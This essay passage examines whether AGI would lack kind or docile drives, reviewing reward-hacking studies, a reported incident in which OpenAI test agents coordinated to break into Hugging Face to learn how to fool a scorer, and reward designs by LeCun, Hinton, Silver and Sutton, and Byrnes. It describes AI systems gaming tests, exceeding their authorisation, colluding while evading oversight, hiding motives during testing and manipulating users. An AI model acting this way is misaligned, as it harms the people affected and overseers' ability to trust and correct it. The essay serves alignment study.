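The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules, so it has a reason to invent a violation. The table gives the results for models that had learned about the tricks from invented documents. The overall rate is the average across several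 tests of misbehaviour.

| Model and training run | Overall misbehaviour | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from that one test, and two runs of the same model could differ greatly. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat in this version. When the researchers described the tricks in the instructions instead, all four models learned to cheat, but misbehaviour hardly increased in the largest. Two models had also become worse after reading the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the cheating was consistent but the wider misbehaviour wasn't.

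In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded the model for cheating. In five training runs, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, where higher is worse. With inoculation prompting, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

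The researchers then tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then gave favourable answers about cheating, even when someone argued with it. But after it had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining links cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that the documents changed the model's answers about cheating without removing that link.

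The success of inoculation suggests that rewarding the cheating was not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. The models were rewarded for cheating with or without the extra instruction, which changed only the meaning of the act. Perhaps a model that cheats against its instructions becomes more like the characters who do this in human writing, who are often bad in other ways. That would support Byrnes's view that language models get their character from imitation. It would also make these experiments a poor test of brain-like AGI, which wouldn't have learned to play those characters.

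Inoculation hasn't always worked. In the institute's experiments, the models whose instructions asked them to cheat had the highest average rate of misbehaviour. When a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the margins of error too wide to conclude much.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour. Their two models scored about zero on Anthropic's tests both before and after learning to cheat, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling the models during training that cheating was terrible. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed, still with no wider effect. The same two models do become broadly misaligned after training on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the invented documents in other studies teach a model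 to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character.

These studies show that a model can learn to cheat at its work and still behave well in most other ways. But dishonesty about tests is itself a loss of decency, and a user whose program doesn't work has good reason to mind. None of the experiments trained a model for nearly as long as Byrnes imagines, so they can't rule out that longer training would eventually eliminate the rest of its good behavior.

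### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine the records. They reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

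The test measured hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

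The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers.

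The investigators had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives an agent.

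This is the clearest real case so far of the kind of motive Byrnes expects from task rewards. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score, because the company's computers seemed to hold useful information. They showed no anger toward the company or interest in harming it. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts very rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it".

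Yet the records don't describe agents that cared only about their own scores. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some risked failing so that others could learn from the attempt, occasionally after another agent had pressed them to volunteer. Cotra adds that they didn't try to benefit from others' work without contributing. Of the 100 in the sample, the AI system found that 21 had helping peers or the group among their motives.

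A few agents also showed something like a conscience. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing a researcher from an account it had no right to use and asked the others for permission. One of them refused, saying this would manipulate a real person, and the agent dropped the idea.

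The agents may have learned this teamwork from human writing, or earlier training may have rewarded it. Either way, the incident doesn't show that they lacked prosocial dispositions. They seem to have had some, but applied them much more to other agents than to the people at Hugging Face. The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. People with ordinary social drives can behave like this too, as when employees hide a colleague's fraud from customers.

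The incident also doesn't fit neatly into Byrnes's dilemma. The agents were language models, and the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is clipped but still recognisably English, so Byrnes's second test doesn't apply. The agents stopped behaving considerately during a long and frustrating task, without any of the centuries of new learning in the sealed box. This is a reason to worry about AGI even if the fifth premise is false, because a considerate character learned from people may not restrain a persistent agent with a task to finish.

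Cotra's personal view is that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. One reader of her post doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description and suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. The two views are compatible, since Byrnes's bank-balance agent would be doing the same.

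It is still unclear how the agents came to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour. If they did, the incident would be evidence that task rewards can weaken what a model learned from people. Another possible explanation is that the agents' consideration for others never extended to a company they encountered only as a set of computers.

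## Whether altruistic or docile drives could be added in time

If AGI doesn't come from imitating people, or if a character learned from people doesn't last through a long task, developers will need another way to make machines kind or obedient. Byrnes's sixth premise is that nobody will add the missing drives in time. It would be false if somebody worked out what to reward, wrote the code for it and built it into the first AGIs before one of them escaped.

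Several researchers have suggested what to reward. LeCun would build in a penalty for people's pain, and Silver and Sutton would let users adjust the reward. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, wants machines with maternal instincts. Byrnes wants to copy a small part of the human social drives.

| Proposal | What the machine would find rewarding | A way it could go wrong |
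|---|---|---|
| LeCun | People's joy, company and praise | It drugs people, who then praise it |
| Silver and Sutton | Measurements that users' feedback favours | It pressures users into giving good feedback |
| Hinton | People's welfare, as a baby's welfare matters to its mother | It overrules adults for their own good |
| Byrnes | Believing that people are happy and think well of it | It cares about the wrong beings, or only while someone could object |

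### Empathy and submission as built-in costs

LeCun's 2022 blueprint has a fixed "intrinsic cost" module that scores the machine's discomfort and a trainable critic. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the critic predicts future discomfort, which the machine tries to minimise over the long run. The intrinsic cost corresponds to a reward function and the critic to a value function, both with the sign reversed.

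LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include some social drives. A robot might feel better when it has company, when people praise it or when people nearby are joyful, and worse when they are in pain. He says nothing should be able to change this module, because otherwise the machine could drift towards bad behaviour.

LeCun returned to the idea in August 2025. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes a LinkedIn post in which he says he would hardwire AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two guardrails he considers essential are submission to humans and empathy, so he wants both a docile drive and a prosocial one. The Decoder lists some simpler rules he would add, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen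 knife.

Byrnes (2023) replies in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what code would produce these drives. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes works out one way to build them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether anyone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Developers then train a neural network to predict the scores, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

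Suppose the robot adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth. A cheerful dinner party might score 9 for interaction, 10 for company, 7 for joy, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, a total of 27. In Byrnes's example, the robot straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. That scores 10 on each of the first four and 1 for pain, a total of 39, the highest possible.

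The robot wouldn't necessarily want to do this, just as Byrnes isn't trying to get heroin himself. But he guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely. The robot might also find scenes that fool the network. For example, it might enjoy films of happy people, start editing its own, and discover that certain textures score higher than any real person does. It could then become dangerous if someone tried to switch the film off.

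The critic could also score unfamiliar plans inaccurately, and a robot that searches through many plans will tend to pick the ones its critic scores too highly. For safety, LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable, but this would also preserve its errors.

The other drives LeCun proposes could work against the social ones. A robot that dislikes running out of power has a reason to take control of its own electricity supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Byrnes says that removing such drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity and many useful goals give a machine similar reasons to seek control.

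*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture (H-JEPA) that might fix these problems. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody ever uses it, as practice in finding faults in safety proposals that AIs write.

The rule about the kitchen knife may be the most dependable part of LeCun's plan, because engineers can build a detector for people near a moving arm and test it thoroughly. But such rules protect people only from dangers that somebody thought to list.

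### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay proposes a reward that depends less on drives chosen in advance. A neural network would compute the reward from measurements of the world, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. If a user complained that her fitness agent was exhausting her, the network could give more weight to sleep and less to steps walked.

They expect this process to correct bad rewards gradually. In their example, signs of human concern would change a paperclip-making machine's reward before the machine used up the Earth's resources.

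The agent would be rewarded for whatever the feedback currently favoured, not for kindness or obedience in themselves, so it would have a reason to influence the feedback. Byrnes's objection that a capable agent could threaten its user is especially serious here, because the feedback is also the means of correcting the agent. The agent could prevent the complaints that were supposed to change its behaviour by frightening its user into silence or, more subtly, by controlling what the user found out.

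The method also takes feedback only from users, so tenants' distress would change the reward of a landlord's agent only if it bothered the landlord. The method could still work well for a fitness agent that could improve its feedback only by giving better advice.

### Maternal instincts

Fortune (2025) reports that Hinton thinks AI will eventually become power-hungry enough to threaten people, and that companies should therefore give it "maternal instincts" so it treats humans as its babies. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he also thinks AI will be too clever for people to keep submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. But Entrepreneur reports that he didn't know how to build such an instinct and was urging researchers to work on it.

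Hinton was still making this case in February 2026, when TechCentral.ie quoted him as asking for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", on the grounds that people can fire an assistant but not their mother. LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of his own, but he makes submission one of his main guardrails, while Hinton seems to have largely given up on it.

Maternal care is a good example of concern that doesn't depend on punishment. A newborn can't punish anyone, and most mothers still look after it when nobody else is around. But a baby controls its mother mainly by crying, and she decides how to respond. She will take scissors away from it however loudly it objects. An AGI with the same instinct might be just as firm with adults about smoking, mountaineering or trying to reprogram it. Human parents also expect their children to grow up and make their own decisions, and Hinton's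 machines would need a similar expectation.

Critics have mostly attacked the maternal metaphor. A TechCentral.ie article calls it sexist for assuming that care is feminine, and Futurism questions whether a maternal instinct exists. Designers could answer the first objection by changing the name. Whether the instinct exists matters more, because if mothers learned to care entirely from experience, there would be no inborn drive to copy.

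### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes has gone further than the others towards explaining how such a drive might work. He proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus produces much of human kindness, and he divides its effects into Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

Suppose Nadia has a friend called Tom. Sympathy Reward makes her feel good when she believes he is enjoying his holiday and bad when she believes he is ill. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when Tom is thinking about Nadia. She feels good if she believes he is grateful to her for lending him a suitcase, and bad if she believes he is annoyed with her.

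Approval Reward also works in imagination. When Nadia hands in a lost wallet, she can picture how Tom would react if he saw her and feel a faint version of the pleasure his praise would give her. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks pride comes from this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that it leads people to follow social norms even when nobody is watching.

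A developer could not get the same result by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want the developer to notice it following the rules. By contrast, Nadia's reward function responds to her own thoughts, so she can feel proud even when no one is watching.

The circuit also has a hostile side. If Nadia regards someone as an enemy, she may enjoy his suffering or want to provoke him. Byrnes would leave this out of an AGI by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so that everyone counts as a friend. He isn't sure this would work, because the machine may have to feel a trace of an emotion to recognise it in someone else.

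### Secret bargains

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why these rewards have to depend on thoughts. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a bargain each day, and nobody else will know what he chooses. On the first day, Omega offers to prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV if Byrnes lets it put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien he could never meet. He accepts, but the bargains get worse each day. By the tenth day, Omega is offering his spouse a small bubble tea in return for vaporising a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, and he refuses.

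Byrnes compares this with an AI in a laboratory that gets away with breaking minor rules and then breaks more important ones. Both he and the AI can do more and more harm without any outside penalty, but each success makes the AI more inclined to continue.

Byrnes refuses the bargain because he knows what would happen to the aliens, and the thought is as unpleasant to him as stubbing his toe. If the tea added 1 point to his score and the thought of the dead planet subtracted 1,000, accepting would score −999. An AI with a behaviour-only reward would score +1, since its reward function couldn't detect what happened to the aliens.

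The brain also has to avoid unlearning this reaction. Byrnes suggests that people have a learned detector for other people, which learns only while simple inborn cues, such as a face or a voice, show that somebody is present. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. This would explain what he couldn't in his exchange with Millidge, which is how the brain withholds the correction that would otherwise teach it not to care.

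Byrnes has since changed his mind about part of this explanation. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he had put too much weight on the pause in learning. A pause alone tends to produce things like phobias and risk aversion, not niceness. He now thinks the important thing is for the reward to respond to the right belief, which in the aliens' case is the belief that they are happy.

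### Caring about the wrong things

An AGI with Sympathy Reward would need to recognise whom to sympathise with. Human faces, voices and ways of walking reliably lead people to care about their families, while bacteria prompt no such care. Many cases, such as bees, fall in between. Some people see bees as little machines until they read an essay about them or their friends start to care about bees.

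An AGI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed. Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to train detectors specifically for humans, and would rely on humans to ask for animals to be treated well. But a machine that wanted to feel better might learn to ignore suffering, as people do when thinking about it is too unpleasant.

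In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, he adds that an AI might pass its tests and then turn out to feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans. This is plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face treated each other more considerately than they treated the company, even though they didn't have Sympathy Reward.

### Forced happiness

Sympathy Reward alone could make an AGI try to give people as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, much as LeCun's robot might. The AGI might also kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

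He hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI take pride in respecting people's wishes. He also argues that a suitable balance exists. Extremely weak sympathy has no effect and extremely strong sympathy overrides everything else, so some strength in between should influence the AGI without taking over. He admits that nobody knows what that strength is.

A hypothetical example shows why the right balance might not last. Suppose an AGI scores each plan by multiplying the happiness the plan brings by s, the strength of the AGI's sympathy, and then adding a number for all its other drives, including the drive for approval.

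| Plan | Happiness | Other drives | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give people the help they ask for | 5 | −0.5 | 5s − 0.5 |
| Drug everyone | 50 | −25 | 50s − 25 |

The AGI will help people as they wish if s is between 0.1 and about 0.54. It does nothing if s is lower and drugs everyone if s is higher. If it invents a drug that brings 500 units of happiness instead of 50, drugging people beats helping them whenever s is above about 0.05. Helping still beats doing nothing only when s is above 0.1, so no value of s makes the AGI choose to help.

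This problem would disappear if the AGI's disapproval of drugging people grew with the benefit, or if it refused to consider any plan that overrode their wishes. Byrnes's argument for a middle setting doesn't guarantee either condition.

Byrnes also raises a slower version of the same worry, in which an AGI that always obeyed social norms could gradually shift them until people accepted the drugs. But an AGI able to plan that far ahead might notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes thinks this failure is possible but no longer thinks it is unavoidable in principle.

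### When nobody can punish

Approval Reward might keep people honest only because somebody could catch them. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more powerful AGI could think of lies that nobody would discover, so the prospect of getting caught would not deter it. If it wanted only admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

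Byrnes sets out the case against this in an imagined debate between an optimist and a pessimist. People can be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also dreads getting caught in a lie that the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered when his honest opinion annoys people. This suggests that he cares more about being an honest person than about avoiding punishment.

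The pessimist points out that people often behave worse when they are isolated or have unchecked power, perhaps because their pride depends on occasional contact with people who might disapprove. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite having great power in Singapore for 30 years. One politician's character is weak evidence about a machine, and Byrnes accepts that Lee's power was never absolute. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

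Much depends on what the AGI learns to be proud of. If it wants a supervisor's approval, seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the supervisor reacts to how it seems. Byrnes would rather base its pride on a desire it already has. For example, a man who loves wine comes to admire other enthusiasts, and then takes pride in his own expertise. Similarly, an AGI that hated confusion might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully.

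Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. He admits that the plan is convoluted, that he is unsure how the mechanism works and that its appeal may come partly from familiarity. Plenty of people who hate being confused are happy to confuse others, so he would still need to show why some become scrupulous about honesty and others don't.

### Building the drives into a machine

To install these drives, developers would first have to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions and label them so that its reward function could use them. One approach would copy the brain and give the AGI emotions of its own. Another would have it watch a lot of video of people, and programmers would then search its network for the concepts it had formed. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. Either would be easier with a complete working model of human emotions, but nobody has one, and Byrnes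 doesn't know how to get one soon.

The AGI would also have to use these concepts when it thought about people. Byrnes would reward it for paying attention to people, as the human brain seems to do. Video could then help it develop sympathy, but a desire for approval would require live conversations, since the people in a recording aren't thinking about the AGI. Developers could at least choose whose approval it wanted, while parents, Byrnes notes, can't control whom their teenagers admire.

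Even if developers managed all this, they would still have to choose between updating the AGI's desires for too long and stopping too soon. Byrnes thinks they will mostly have to let the updating continue. In *6 reasons*, he says nobody knows how to build Approval Reward and that it is quite different from anything in the research literature.

### What experiments have found in the hypothalamus

Experiments on mice have shown that particular cells in the hypothalamus control some social behaviours. In 2014, Zheng Wu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory studied neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that produce a chemical called galanin. When the researchers destroyed these neurons, males and females became much worse at caring for pups. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, but they stopped attacking and groomed the pups when the researchers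 switched these neurons on with light.

This partly answers Futurism's question. Mice do have inborn machinery for parental care, although it isn't only maternal, because fathers use it too.

Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) traced where these neurons send their signals. One connection promoted grooming. Another, to a region that contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups. A third made them less interested in other adults. The connection to the dopamine region is the most relevant to AGI because dopamine helps train the learning subsystem. This connection suggests that the hypothalamus can motivate mice to make an effort to reach pups, as well as trigger a fixed action.

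Ye Emily Wu and colleagues (2021) studied something closer to sympathy. Mice groomed companions that had just been stressed, and the grooming seemed to calm the companions. The researchers could increase or reduce the grooming by controlling neurons in the amygdala that connect to the medial preoptic area.

Dulac's more recent work on loneliness, which Byrnes cites, shows that a social drive can rely on crude inputs. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a barrier but could not touch them still behaved as if they were isolated. A drive like this can make an animal seek company without making it care how its companions feel.

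Another experiment showed that such a circuit can easily act on the wrong target. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues in David Anderson's laboratory stimulated neurons in a different part of the hypothalamus, and male mice attacked whatever was nearby, including an inflated glove. A builder who copied a circuit for care would also have to copy whatever normally directs it at the right animal.

None of these experiments found the circuit that Byrnes describes. He calls its cell groups hypothesised, and he expects a friend's approval to depend on thoughts that researchers can't easily measure in a mouse. To test Sympathy Reward, researchers would need to find hypothalamic cells that respond when an animal merely learns that an absent companion is in trouble. They would then need to show that the response acts as a punishment and changes what the animal does next. Approval Reward would be even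 harder to test, because a mouse may have no concept of what another mouse thinks of it.

### Docility or altruism

Docility looks easier to build than altruism. A machine could follow instructions without knowing what makes a life go well, and developers can check whether it stopped when they told it to. Customers will pay for docility, and language models are already roughly docile. But if developers reward only the obedience they can see, a capable agent might learn to obey only when someone is checking.

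Researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it helps people with what they are trying to do and lets them correct it. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes thinks corrigibility would be harder to achieve than his preferred plan. An AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. He expects even an AGI that took pride in being helpful to flatter people, because most people don't think it's helpful to keep pressing a point after someone has asked to drop it.

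Byrnes imagines an optimist replying that flattery does little damage when people can check the work. A flattering AGI could still write a program that passes a thorough test. Byrnes objects that nobody can easily check a plan for protecting the world from other AGIs, which is the job he most wants done. For developers with more modest aims, docility may therefore be a better target than he suggests.

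Approval Reward might produce some docility anyway. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that people change course when the person they are trying to help dislikes the help, because they care what that person thinks. He also says that Approval Reward doesn't push people to protect their current desires. For example, someone whose friends admire open-mindedness may be glad when her values change. An AGI with the same reward might let its developers correct it if it admired them and believed they would respect it for accepting correction.

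Either drive alone would leave some people unprotected. A purely docile AGI would obey a corrupt official, or anyone who stole the official's password, as readily as it would obey an honest official. If the AGI were purely altruistic, it would refuse the corrupt official's harmful orders, but it might also refuse to let engineers correct a mistaken idea it had of what is good for people.

A docile machine gives developers a chance to fix other mistakes, including a badly designed prosocial drive, while an altruistic one might never let them improve its altruism. This seems a good reason to work on docility first, provided the people in charge are trustworthy and somebody can remove them if they aren't.

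Byrnes's favourite plan falls between altruism and docility, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail. He would build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AGI that works out how to deal with the danger from future AIs, tells people the truth about it and leaves the decisions to them. It would have to care enough about the future to work on the right problems, but not so much that it acted unilaterally.

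A reader of that post proposes relying on neither drive and instead making an AI so averse to risk that it would accept a small, certain payment over a chance of taking power. The reader cites *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Byrnes replies by imagining that people ask an AI how to stop somebody else's hostile AI from destroying everything. Suppose rebelling has a 50% chance of giving the AI its ideal outcome, while honest advice, which people may not take, has a chance X of giving it a good but lesser outcome. If failure is equally bad either way, rebelling is better for the AI whenever X is 50% or less, however much it dislikes risk.

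The reader replies that people could let the AI carry out its own advice, which would make X very high. Byrnes thinks an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted without waiting for anyone to pay it.

### Correcting motives after the fact

Developers may not have to get the drives right at the start if they can repair them later. They have handled most faults in AI this way so far, and Silver and Sutton have the same approach in mind. Byrnes argues that the cycle of training, checking and correcting stops working once the agent understands it, because the agent can then hide its motives or act before anyone corrects them.

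Repairs can also make tests less informative. Suppose developers train 100 agents, 20 of which are willing to break rules when it benefits them. Tests expose 15 of the 20, and retraining cures ten of those but teaches the other five to behave well only during tests. When the developers test again, all 100 agents pass. The repairs have halved the number of bad agents, but the tests can't detect the ten that remain.

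In August 2026, Anthropic carried out an automated repair of ten alignment failures in language models. Automation could greatly affect Byrnes's premise about timing, because a developer that can repair faults quickly might keep up with models that improve quickly. But developers can only repair failures they know about. Repairing ten known failures doesn't show how many others a model has, or whether a more capable model would hide its failures.

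In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. So at least one company has found a fault of the kind Byrnes worries about before release, and has held the model back because of it. This counts against any version of his premise in which developers ignore the warnings until it is too late.

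However, withholding a model doesn't correct its motives. An AGI could also escape from a company that never released it, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests openly, but an AGI that understood why its developers were testing it would have a reason to stay within its limits until the tests were over.

Repairing a brain-like AGI would also be harder because it would have no character learned from human writing for its developers to strengthen. They would have to create the missing drive while the AGI was already capable of resisting them.

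In Byrnes's scenario, developers would also have little time to add such drives. One team already has a powerful but ruthless brain-like AGI in its laboratory and wants to know what to change. He expects other teams to catch up within a year or two, possibly within months, partly because most groups working towards brain-like AGI are committed to publishing their ideas and code. But if one team published a reward function that made machines kind or docile without making them less capable, the others could copy it as quickly as they had copied the learner.

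Someone would need to have that reward function nearly ready when the learner arrived. Byrnes has sketched one, and the mouse experiments make parts of it more plausible, but no one has built even a small agent that takes pride in being honest. If the learner is decades away, researchers might well finish the work. If it is only a few years away, the premise will probably be true for human-like social drives, and developers would have to rely on a cruder kind of obedience that might not last.
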